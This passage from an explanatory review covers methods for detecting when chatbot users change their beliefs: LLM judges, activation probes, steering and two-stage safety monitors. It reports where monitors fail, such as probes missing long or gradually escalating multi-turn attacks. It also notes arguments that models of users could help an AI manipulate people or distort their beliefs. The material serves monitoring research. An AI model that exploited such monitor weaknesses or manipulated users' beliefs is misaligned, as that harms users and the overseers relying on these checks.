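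Pohl and colleagues also found that people kept their stance more often than the models predicted, but moved further when they did change it. Judges that err this way would also do badly in PUPPET compared with a guess of "no change", because they would predict small shifts for many people who hadn't moved and underestimate the few large shifts. But the participants only read comments, so the models had no replies to show who was wavering.

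### When the judge can't see the user's answer

Much of what a judge knows may come from the user's side of the conversation. If the user types "I hadn't counted the sleep as a cost," the judge doesn't have to work out whether the argument was persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models without such clues, using 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. In each pair, one reply had earned a delta from the original poster and the other had not. Each model read the post and one reply, then played the role of the poster and decided whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

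The models agreed slightly with the real posters, with kappas from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since exactly half of the replies had earned a delta. Some of the apparent errors may be labeling errors, because some posters who were persuaded didn't award a delta.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had worked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so taking a vote among several models would not remove the errors they share.

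Some of those errors came from the cues the models used. Posters were more likely to reward replies that introduced new vocabulary and sounded confident. The models favoured replies whose wording stayed close to the original post, and confident wording did not reliably affect their predictions. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight became less likely to predict a change of mind. Developers who compare judges therefore need to keep the prompt's wording the same.

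The scores aren't directly comparable with those from PUPPET, which used a numerical scale and whole conversations. Rerunning the PUPPET judges without the user's messages would show how much the judges depend on what the user types.

### Keeping track of an earlier belief

PUPPET's judges received the first rating as a number. In ordinary logs, a judge has to infer both the earlier and later beliefs from the text. The judge needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel, and must also remember a belief that the user has since given up.

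Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested this in conversations between two copies of a language model. Before generating each conversation, they planned which character's belief would change and at what turn. In one example, a customer assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it requires 24 hours' notice. Each message comes with a hidden thought that states what the character believes, so the researchers know the right answer at every point. They used the conversations to write 5,794 four-option multiple-choice questions, which they gave to six models.

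| What the question asks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5% |
| What does the character believe now? | 63.9% |
| What did the character believe before the change? | 27.7% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The models were reasonably good at detecting a change and identifying the new belief, but barely better than chance at recalling the old one. The best of them, Llama-3.3-70B, answered 40.9% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly. Llama-3.1-8B got only 12.1% right, about half the rate expected from guessing, which suggests that it tended to choose a particular wrong answer. That answer was probably the new belief, which is one of the wrong options in the restaurant example. Nguyen and colleagues likewise attribute the pattern to recency bias, in which the latest information outweighs what came before.

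A judge with this weakness could correctly identify that a user now favours leaving her job but not that she defended the job at first, and so miss the shift. One solution is to estimate the user's stance after each message and save it, so that the judge doesn't have to reconstruct earlier stances.

Models would probably score lower at detecting changes in real conversations. The characters signal each change with phrases such as "I just realized," and the researchers kept only conversations in which another language model had detected all the planned changes. Real users often change their minds without announcing it. The six models were fairly old or small by the time the paper appeared, so stronger models may recall earlier beliefs better.

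### From a state of mind to the next exchange

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on human conversations, including PersuasionForGood, counselling sessions and emotional support chats. In the first task, the models read an excerpt and had to identify one speaker's mental state, with separate questions about the speaker's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions, knowledge and trust in the other person. In the second, the models saw a written profile of these six states instead of the conversation, and had to choose which of four continuations fitted it.

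Most models did well on the first task and very badly on the second. GPT-5 answered 93% to 95% of the questions about mental states correctly, depending on the type of conversation, but chose the right continuation only 15% to 17% of the time. Most of the others also scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, choosing the right continuation 80% to 87% of the time.

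Such low scores mean that something in the wrong continuations, which GPT-4o had written to closely resemble the right one, led the models to choose them. When Yadav and colleagues replaced them with excerpts from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's accuracy on the counselling items rose to 95%, although a model can answer those versions correctly just by matching the topic. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4o may have left traces of its style in the options, even though people checked them.

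The researchers gave 20 of the counselling items to two experts to show that the difficult version was solvable. A professional counsellor got all of them right, and a co-author who specialises in coding dialogue got 80%, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. This is good evidence that the items can be solved, but 20 items are too few to establish how far most models fall short of experts. Untrained participants attempted only the first task and scored 24% to 32%. The researchers attributed these scores partly to lapses in concentration, so the scores are not a fair measure of how well people read one another.

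Withholding the conversation prevents a model from choosing a continuation just because it stays on topic, but it also makes the task unlike belief-shift prediction in PUPPET, where the judge has the whole transcript. Accuracy rose steadily as Yadav and colleagues restored more of the dialogue. The low scores show that most of these models make poor use of a description of someone's state of mind alone. They are weaker evidence about how well the same models would predict a final rating after reading what the user wrote.

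## Reading the model's internal activations

An LLM judge reads a conversation and writes out a number. It first computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Some of these activations may hold information about the user that the judge's answer leaves out. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations as its input.

A model's activations may contain information about speakers' beliefs, even if the model was trained only to predict text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that predicting how a web forum discussion continues requires simulating the people in it, including their goals and personality traits. If a model represents whether a speaker has accepted an argument, a probe might detect it. Probes began as a diagnostic tool for this kind of question, but developers have since adapted them into safety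 monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes.

### How a probe produces a score

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it produces a list of numbers, the activation vector, for every token. A researcher picks one layer and one token, often the last token of a message, and takes the vector $h$ found there. The probe then computes

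$$\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ is a table of weights with one row for each class, such as "persuaded" and "not persuaded", and $b$ holds one constant for each class. $Wh + b$ gives each class a raw score $z_k$. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by dividing each $e^{z_k}$ by the sum of these terms over all classes. Training starts from arbitrary values of $W$ and $b$ and adjusts them in small steps to make the correct labels of the training conversations more probable, while the language model stays unchanged.

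Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, the first usually high after agreement and the second usually high after objections. Training might give "persuaded" the weights (1, −1) and the constant −0.5, and "not persuaded" the weights (−1, 1) and the constant 0.5. If $h$ is (1.4, 0.3) after the job user types "Maybe you're right," the raw score is 1.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.6 for "persuaded" and −0.6 for "not persuaded." Softmax converts these scores to a probability of 0.77 for "persuaded." The other invented vectors in the table are scored the same way.

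| The user's message | Her rating | $h$ | Probe's score for "persuaded" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hasn't slept properly since spring, but the pay is good | 40 | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.12 |
| "I hadn't counted the sleep as a cost." | 60 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.31 |
| "Maybe you're right." | 64 | (1.4, 0.3) | 0.77 |
| "I do have a mortgage, though." | 58 | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.20 |
| "I'll see what's out there." | 57 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.55 |

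The scores and the ratings peak at the same message, but otherwise they differ. Her rating made its big jump one message earlier, and the mortgage lowered it by only 6 points, while the probe's score fell most of the way back to where it began. The final score of 0.55 is the probability of a label, so it isn't equivalent to a rating of 55 and doesn't measure how far her view moved.

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, and nobody decides in advance what each one stands for. A probe with thousands of weights and only a couple of hundred training conversations can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new conversations counts as evidence.

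The result also depends on which token's score is used. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) considers several ways of combining the scores from the tokens in a text, including the mean, the maximum and the score of the last token. In a long message, the mean would dilute a high score on one enthusiastic word, while the maximum would preserve it.

### Probes for outcome, strategy and personality

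Jaipersaud and colleagues used probes to study persuasion, applying them to layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Their outcome probe classifies whether someone was persuaded. Their strategy probe classifies persuasion attempts as appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, and five personality probes each classify one of the "Big Five" traits (such as agreeableness) as high or low. They trained each probe on about 100 conversations per class.

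GPT-4o wrote the training conversations. The prompts specified the topic, the roles (such as a resident and a homeowners' board), the characters' style of arguing and the outcome. In one prompt, the board member was to accept the proposal clearly in his third reply. The labels therefore record the outcome specified in the prompt, which doesn't always occur in the dialogue. In one conversation labelled a success, a teacher argues for a new teaching method, and the principal ends up "more optimistic" and wanting to discuss the next steps. A strict labeller might not count that as agreement.

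The researchers tested the outcome probe on 186 conversations from DailyPersuasion, where language models wrote both sides, and 401 from PersuasionForGood, where people discussed a donation. They chose layer 26 partly because layers in that region did best on DailyPersuasion, so the results on that dataset probably overstate the probe's performance a little.

To see when the outcome becomes detectable, they scored the first message alone, then the first two, and so on. On DailyPersuasion, the AUROC stayed low for most of the conversation and reached a perfect 1.0 at the second-last turn. On PersuasionForGood it was highest at turns 8, 10 and 12, around the time people usually say whether they will donate. It was lower during the greetings and introductions of turns 1 to 7, and again during the closing formalities of turns 16 to 19. (The paper plots the mid-conversation peak but doesn't state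 its value.)

In both datasets, the probe works best around the point where the user announces a decision. This makes it useful for searching old logs, but less promising for detecting that a user is wavering before she writes about it, since the AUROC would have to rise earlier.

The score also fell after the person had made a decision. In one conversation, a person expresses interest in donating at turn 10 and then discusses the practicalities. The researchers suggest that this kind of later text misleads the model, since a user who asks how to pay hasn't become less convinced. Software could avoid this problem by saving the score from every turn instead of relying on the last one.

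The outcome probe was right 91% of the time on single messages from DailyPersuasion, without the surrounding conversation. But this test left out messages that GPT-4o had labelled "uncertain" rather than persuasive or non-persuasive. One of the uncertain messages in the paper's annotated dialogue begins "Well, maybe you're right." So the 91% doesn't cover the kind of message that human labellers disagree about.

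The labels for PersuasionForGood may also record promises to donate rather than actual donations. Jaipersaud and colleagues describe them as donation decisions and say that the dataset consists mostly of successes, but only 54% of the people in the full dataset donated. "Mostly successes" better describes the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues labelled by hand, in which 236 people promised to donate and 148 of those then gave something. Even if the 64 people who didn't promise had all donated, there would be only 212 donors, fewer than the 232 successes in the probe's test set. If the human conversations in the test set come from those 300, as a note on sample sizes suggests, the labels must record promises, which are much easier to detect than donations because they appear in the text.

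### Comparison with simply asking the model

Prompting Llama-3.2-3B with the question instead produced an AUROC that peaked at roughly the same turns and nearly as high. For outcomes, the probe's main advantage over prompting the same model is speed.

That advantage depends on already having the activations. An operator who probes the chatbot that is writing the replies has them, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* assumes this setup. Jaipersaud and colleagues don't count the time it takes to produce activations, but anyone who wants to probe somebody else's transcripts has to run them through Llama first. After that, each extra question takes almost no additional computation, whereas a prompted judge has to do more work for each one.

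The comparison on strategy looks better for the probe, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-4 and a human labeller agreed poorly on strategies (a kappa of 0.33, against 0.80 for outcomes on DailyPersuasion), so the researchers had no trustworthy labels and used GPT-4.1-Nano's output as a reference instead. For each turn, they averaged the strategy probabilities over all conversations and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance (0 for identical distributions) between the probe's averages and the reference's. On most turns, the probe was closer to the reference than the prompted Llama was.

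A probe whose results are close to GPT-4.1-Nano's can still be wrong, especially as that model seems to have labelled greetings as emotional appeals. Averages can also match when the individual labels don't. If the reference labels are emotion for one conversation and credibility for another, and the probe swaps them, the distance between the averages is zero even though both of the probe's labels are wrong.

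For personality, no method was best overall. The probe did best on extraversion but worse than prompting on conscientiousness. The researchers converted each probability to the usual five-point scale with $1 + 4p$, which treats confidence as the strength of the trait. Someone who is certainly, but only slightly, more extraverted than average would score close to 5.

### A friendly goodbye and a clarifying question

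In one of the human conversations, a person who has asked several sensible questions about the charity writes, "I just can't see doing that." The outcome score drops sharply, as it should. The person then refuses a second time. When the two wish each other a good day, the score rises again, although nothing suggests that the person has reconsidered.

The training data probably explain this. The prompts for the synthetic conversations ruled out opening greetings and small talk and usually put the decision in the last message. The probe was therefore trained on few if any polite farewells after a refusal, and the warm words in its training data came with acceptance. Real users often thank a chatbot whether or not they agree with it, and a probe with this fault would wrongly count many of them as persuaded.

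The second mistake came from a different probe. When someone asked for information "to have a further look" at the charity, the agreeableness score fell steeply, as if the request were resistance. But the same person offered 50 cents four turns later.

Jaipersaud and colleagues also used the probes' personality scores to find refusals. They flagged anyone whose agreeableness score was below 0.2 or whose neuroticism score was above 0.8. At turns 3 to 5, this caught a large share of the people who refused, with few false alarms. The probes may be picking up an argumentative tone, which is an early sign of refusal in anyone, so the result doesn't establish that disagreeable people are hard to persuade. One person with low agreeableness complained about charity executives' salaries and the poor pay for the task, but still gave 50 cents. Another, with high agreeableness, gave nothing that day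 because they wanted to visit the website and donate with their daughter. The second person counts as unpersuaded here, but a belief rating might well have shown a large shift.

The researchers also deleted words one at a time to see which ones the outcome probe depended on. Deleting "No" or "Not" changed the score a lot, while deleting "Ok" changed it less. It makes sense for the probe to depend on these words, but software that only counts words would also respond to "No".

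### Failures that GPT-4.1 wrote

To balance the test sets, Jaipersaud and colleagues added failed conversations written by GPT-4.1, so the probe could have scored well by detecting GPT-4.1's writing. In PersuasionForGood, people wrote all the successful conversations, so any difference between human writing and GPT-4.1's that the probe detected would have raised the AUROC.

The paper's appendix gives the prompt for these extra conversations but not their number, and it reports no test for authorship. If the human part of the test set is the 300 hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the other 101 of the 401, or about 60% of the 169 failures.

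Even so, authorship is probably not the main explanation. Models wrote both the successes and the failures in the training data, so recognising a human author could not have helped the probe learn its labels. A writer's style also shows from the first few lines, but the AUROC was lower there than in the middle.

A more likely problem is that GPT-4.1 writes blunter refusals than people do when asked for a conversation in which persuasion fails. These failures would then be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to style. The researchers could check this by recomputing the AUROC on the human conversations alone.

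### The floor and the ceiling for a probe

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows what simpler methods achieve on the same data. He places each score between a floor, which is how well some simple description of the input predicts the target, and a ceiling, which is how well anything could predict it from the full input. The probe's share of the gap is

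$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Each term is a share of the variation in the target. Suppose word counts predict 10% of the variation in users' belief shifts, the whole transcript predicts 30%, and a probe predicts 20%. The probe then covers half of the gap between word counts and the transcript. If word counts alone predicted 20%, the same probe would add nothing.

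Jaipersaud and colleagues compared their probe with prompted language models but not with word counts. Garg shows that this comparison can be informative when the training and test data differ. A classifier was trained on counts of short runs of letters and words in true and false statements about which number is larger. It scored 0.49, no better than guessing, on statements about Spanish–English translations. Published probes for truth reached 0.97 on the same test, so they were using more than wording. An equivalent check for persuasion would be to train a word-count classifier on the synthetic conversations and test it on PersuasionForGood.

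The more basic limit is that a model's activations can't contain more information about the user than the text they are computed from. If two users have conversations that are identical word for word, one may type "Maybe you're right" because she is convinced, and the other because he wants to change the subject. The activations are the same, so the probe's scores are too. A probe may make better use of a transcript than other methods do, but it can't directly measure what the user believes.

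The probe in this study read the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, which took no part in the conversations. Those activations show how one small model represents a dialogue between other parties, so they can't show what a persuasive chatbot computed about the user when it chose its next argument. Jaipersaud and colleagues used a separate model for convenience, and expect probes to be most useful on the model doing the persuading.

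### What a model represents about its user

*Language Models Model Us*, a forum post, argues that a strong model of the listener and their beliefs would help an AI system deceive or manipulate people. Research on such models of users began with simpler attributes than belief. In 2024 a group including Yida Chen and Fernanda Viégas trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Chen, Wu and colleagues), reports similar directions in the activations of several open-weight chatbots.

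Viegas (2024), in slides for a talk, asked whether such a probe captures attributes of users or only of their words. When someone types that they own a Rolls-Royce, the socioeconomic probe labels them as wealthy. The label could reflect an inference about the user or just an association between the car and money. One could test this by entering "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" and checking whether the score changes. A similar test for belief would compare "You're right" with "My sister says you're right."

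Garg re-examined the 2024 probes and found that the wording alone explains their scores. A classifier that counted short word sequences reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, depending on the attribute, compared with 0.94 to 0.98 for the probes. Language models had role-played the users in these conversations so as to reveal the attribute, so high scores can't show whether the model has a representation of its user.

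*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found something similar in a model's activations for written profiles of readers. The profiles formed clear groups based on their vocabulary, but the groups had essentially no relation to the genres that the 1,500 readers had reviewed most. Clustering finds the largest differences, though, so a probe trained on genre labels might still have found information about taste that the groups didn't reflect.

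Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether probes trained on planted cues work on natural conversations. They planted each cue by putting a sentence that revealed an attribute before an ordinary request. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with penalties for both misses and false alarms. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of conversation.

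Some of that gap may come from the labels. Nobody knew who the real users were, so on natural conversations the probes were scored against the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question about the user. Only the probes trained on natural conversations had learned from labels of this kind. Still, persuasion probes may have the same problem, because their training data often consist of characters instructed to accept or refuse.

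In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B had representations of users with a similar geometry. When the researchers transferred a user's representation between two models that had disagreed, the receiving model switched to the first model's answer 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random transfer. Reading a stand-in model therefore gives some indication of what another model represents about a user, but not a dependable one.

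A probe can detect only the categories in its training labels. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a decoder trained to extract a wider range of inferences about the user, such as that the user is paranoid, and reports that it did better than questioning the model directly. Transformer Circuits Thread describes a more general tool that uses two language models, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to try to rebuild the vector from that description. A description such as "the user is giving in" would be easier to check than a score alone, but the user could still be giving in outwardly without changing their mind.

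### Representing someone else's belief

Persuasion concerns what another person believes at a given moment. Unlike age and income, those beliefs can change, and they may differ from the facts and from the model's own arguments. Psychologists study the ability to track other people's beliefs with false-belief tasks. In one, a character leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and someone moves them to a shelf. The participant, who knows where the keys are, has to predict where the character will look.

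*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) studied models' activations on false-belief stories. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers gave the stories to Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and trained linear probes on the models' attention heads, which move information between tokens. The results suggest that the models represent the character's belief separately from what the reader knows.

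The survey also reports that the representation of other people's beliefs changed with the wording of the prompt, even where the wording should have made no difference, while the representation of the reader's knowledge was fairly stable. A persuasion probe needs the representation of other people's beliefs, so before trusting one, a developer would want to check that its score stays the same when the system prompt changes and the conversation doesn't.

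### Changing the representation to see what happens

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes, which is called steering. In the two-number example, the weights for "persuaded" point in the direction (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the job user's opening vector turns (0.2, 0.7) into (1.2, −0.3) and raises the score from 0.12 to 0.88. If the model then stopped arguing for the calmer job and began to suggest vacancies, that would be evidence that its replies depend on this representation. Steering would not change the user's statement that the pay is good or their rating of 40 for the proposition.

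Steering does change what models write. In the false-belief study, steering along the probes' directions altered the models' performance, even on tasks that the probes had not been trained for. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a forum project on Llama-3.2-3B, the unsteered model was poor at naming the user's age and adapting its replies, even though a probe could detect age from its activations. Steering the model towards the user's real age group improved both, and steering it the opposite way made both worse. One commenter on the project suspected that the probe was partly detecting the topic and the prompt, which could happen if the children in the data mostly asked about homework, for example.

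Holmov and colleagues based their method on steering. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user in about 58,000 conversations, covering 13 attributes such as income, trust in AI and whether the user seeks truth or confirmation. They then learned two sets of weights, $A$ and $B$. $A$ compresses the activation vector into 128 numbers, $v = Ah$, and $B$ adds those numbers to the activations of another copy of the model that isn't given the conversation, $h' = h + Bv$. Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives the same answers about the user as the first. The second copy receives nothing else from the conversation, so the 128 numbers must contain the information about the user that it needs to match those answers.

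Editing these numbers in Llama-3.1-8B switched the model's answer about the user to a chosen alternative 78% of the time. Editing the full activation vector did so 21% of the time, and a random edit of the same size did so 13% of the time. In open-ended use, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low led the model to suggest cheaper travel, with the prompt unchanged. Editing the user's inferred intent also changed how often the model refused requests.

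The edits were not very precise. When the researchers changed one attribute, the answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average, so some of the difference in the replies may come from attributes the researchers did not mean to edit. None of the 13 attributes is a belief in a particular proposition. The work makes it plausible that chatbots adapt to an internal representation of their users, but it does not show whether that representation includes how convinced the user is.

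### Probes and users' own ratings

No one appears to have published a test of a probe against users' own ratings of their beliefs. Researchers tested the persuasion probes against promises or donations and GPT-4's labels, and the user probes against assigned roles or the model's own answers, rather than against before-and-after ratings.

The closest comparison uses a language model in place of the user. *Don't Ask* (2026) had models rate states such as their own interest and focus from 0 to 9 over ten turns, and compared the ratings with probe scores for the same states. Both changed over the conversation, but for three of the four states the ratings rose while the probe scores fell. This shows that a probe and a rating with the same name can diverge within a few turns. It doesn't show which of them was wrong, and a model's report about itself is a strange thing to check a probe against.

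*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) uses the probabilities of a model's possible answers instead of its activations. One model plays the person being persuaded. At each turn, the software copies the conversation, adds a yes-or-no question about the belief, and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Because the question goes into a copy, it can't influence the rest of the conversation, as asking a person could. But 83.3% of the readings were close to a definite yes or no, so a move from 40 to 57 would be hard to detect with a measure like this.

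The data for a proper test exist. Shen and colleagues have 1,035 conversations with ratings before and after, and an open-weight model could process all of the transcripts. Researchers could train a probe on some participants' shifts and test it on others', ideally with different topics. The goal would be to beat the correlation of 0.46 that GPT-4o achieved as a judge, and a predictor that used only word counts and the first rating would be the minimum baseline. Researchers could also use the turn-by-turn ratings that Moore and colleagues collected to check whether a probe responds when a rating jumps, as the job user's did after the remark about her sleep, or only when the user types something that sounds like agreement.

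## Screening live conversations

The detectors described so far worked on conversations prepared by researchers, who had a first rating, knew which proposition to track, or at least knew that somebody had tried to persuade the user. A company looking for belief shifts in its chatbot's everyday conversations has only the text, and most of it probably contains no shift worth finding.

### What live traffic leaves out

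The job user probably wouldn't begin an ordinary chat by rating a proposition at 40. She might ask for help with an email to her manager, mention halfway through that she isn't sleeping, and only then ask about notice periods. If she doesn't mention leaving her job until after the model has suggested it, the log doesn't contain her original view.

An LLM judge can estimate her starting point from her early messages, but any error in that estimate carries over into the estimated shift. Suppose the judge's estimates of her first and last ratings each have a typical error of 14 points. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the estimated shift is $\sqrt{14^2 + 14^2}$, or about 20 points, which is more than the 17 points she actually moved.

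The operator also has to decide which propositions to track. A fixed list, such as claims about vaccines and elections, lets the operator compare conversations but leaves out personal decisions like hers. A language model could instead extract propositions from each conversation, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly reports a shift for 2% of unchanged propositions, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one shift in 18% of conversations that contain ten unchanged propositions.

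Real conversations also mix several topics. Anthropic gives the example of a conversation about a difficult situation at work, which can include advice about a colleague, career coaching and a discussion of possible burnout. The user in the job example could accept the advice about her colleague but reject the advice to leave. A detector that gives the whole conversation one score for agreement would not separate the two responses.

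### A thousand shifts in a million conversations

Suppose that 1,000 of one million conversations contain a shift worth finding. A detector flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and 2% of the other 999,000 (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 800 conversations correctly and 19,980 wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that contain such a shift, is 800 / 20,780, or about 4%.

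The same detector would have a precision of 98% on a test set where half the conversations contained a shift. A flag multiplies the odds of a real shift by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. This raises the odds from 1:1 to 40:1 in the balanced test set, but only from 1:999 to about 1:25 in the million conversations.

A second check on the flagged conversations can multiply the odds by another 90 if it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and if its errors are independent of the first detector's.

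| Stage | Real shifts flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 800 | 19,980 | 4% |
| Second check, independent errors | 720 | about 200 | 78% |
| Second check, passes 20% of the first detector's false alarms | 720 | about 4,000 | 15% |

The last row shows what happens when both detectors make the same kind of mistake. If the first one flags a conversation because it classifies a polite "That makes sense, thanks" as a change of mind, the second may well flag it too. An operator therefore needs to measure the second detector's false-alarm rate on conversations that the first has flagged, since its rate on ordinary conversations could be much lower.

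The two stages together also miss 280 of the 1,000 real cases, and reviewers who read only flagged conversations won't see them. Those 280 are among about 999,000 unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 3,600 of them, on average, to find one.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. Shifts of a few points on some question are probably much more common, while large shifts on important questions may be rarer. Precision also improves if the operator screens only the topics where shifts are more common. If one conversation in 100 on a topic contains a shift, the first detector alone would have a precision of 29%.

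### Two-stage systems

The monitors in the studies below are designed to detect risky topics, requests for help with cyberattacks, spam or dishonest answers, not belief shifts. Their results are still useful because detecting belief shifts involves some of the same problems with unfamiliar text and scarce examples.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested whether probes could find conversations that might lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The researchers trained the probes on text that GPT-4o had written and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with detected 55%. If one case in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of the cases flagged by the probe would be high-stakes, compared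 with about 5% of those flagged by the language model.

The researchers conclude that neither a probe nor a language model would be adequate as the only monitor if false alarms directly affected users. They suggest using a probe, which needs little compute, as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a language model. In their tests, this combination performed better than either method alone with the same amount of compute. Adding the language model helped even when it was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made partly different errors.

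The researchers' rule for choosing uncertain cases wouldn't work for rare events, however. They sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe's and the language model's scores. This suited their test sets, because half the cases were high-stakes and the median therefore fell near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in 1,000 contains a shift, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and the operator should check those with the highest scores instead. The researchers also removed ambiguous texts from the test sets, whereas a live system has to score them.

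In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google researchers describe a probe that screens prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The system uses the probe's classification when the score falls below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the other prompts to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of the prompts, the error was lower than with either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. Google has since started using probes of this kind in Gemini.

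To set the thresholds, the researchers weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They weighted a false alarm on a harmless security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack. An operator looking for belief shifts would also have to choose weights, and the right ones depend on what the operator does with a flag. False alarms do less harm if the flags only go into a monthly statistic than if the chatbot interrupts a user to tell her that she may have been influenced.

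### Long prompts and slow changes

The Gemini study also shows that a detector can fail badly when the input differs from its training data. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request appeared before, after or within a large amount of code.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
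|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted mean over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over a very long prompt dilutes the few tokens that matter, so the first two probes missed almost all of the long attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens solves this but causes false alarms, because a few of a million harmless tokens will probably score high by chance. For further tests, the researchers chose a probe that averages the scores within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

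That solution would not work as well for belief shifts. A harmful request can fit within a few tokens, but a shift is a difference between what the user says at two points that may be thousands of tokens apart. The best window might contain "Maybe you're right," but it wouldn't contain the earlier message in which she defended her salary.

The multi-turn attacks are the closest comparison because they start harmlessly and become malicious over several turns. The chosen probe missed 26% of them, three times the rate for short attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. Those conversations were synthetic, and the attackers in them had a reason to hide what they wanted. Most users who change their minds don't hide it, but they may not say so explicitly.

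Training directly on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. A less demanding remedy is to collect a few examples from the setting where the detector will run. In the study of high-stakes conversations, adding 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, noticeably improved the probes. Mixing synthetic and real examples worked better than using real ones alone, even with 256 real examples.

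### Training on a handful of real cases

An operator who starts looking for belief shifts may have only a few confirmed examples but almost unlimited other conversations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes with this kind of imbalance. They trained some on 1 to 10 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, and others on equal numbers of both. They did the same with honest and dishonest answers from a language model.

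With so few positive examples, adding extra negative ones raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The advantage almost disappeared when the researchers had 50 or more positive examples. It also didn't carry over reliably to a different kind of text. On spam text messages, the probes trained with extra negatives detected slightly fewer cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

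Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real emails. Increasing the positive examples by a factor of 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because they began to learn the language model's style.

The word "reliable" in the title needs some qualification. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only examples that the model already classified correctly. They also tested every probe on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the results don't show how many false alarms the probes would raise for each real case in live traffic.

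Unlike emails in a spam dataset, live conversations don't come with labels, so an operator who uses 1,750 random conversations as negative examples would be assuming that none contains a belief shift. If one in 1,000 does, about two of the negatives would be mislabeled, which is a serious error when there are only five known positives to learn from.

### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

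Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, screened 1,499,397 randomly chosen consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for three forms of what they call disempowerment potential. The first, reality distortion potential, arises when the AI may lead a user to false beliefs about the world. The second arises when a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, and the third when a user lets it make or carry out decisions that depend on the user's values.

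Each form has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. Reality distortion is mild when the AI lets a minor factual error pass, and severe when it confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. The researchers also rated four conditions that might make users easier to influence: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis.

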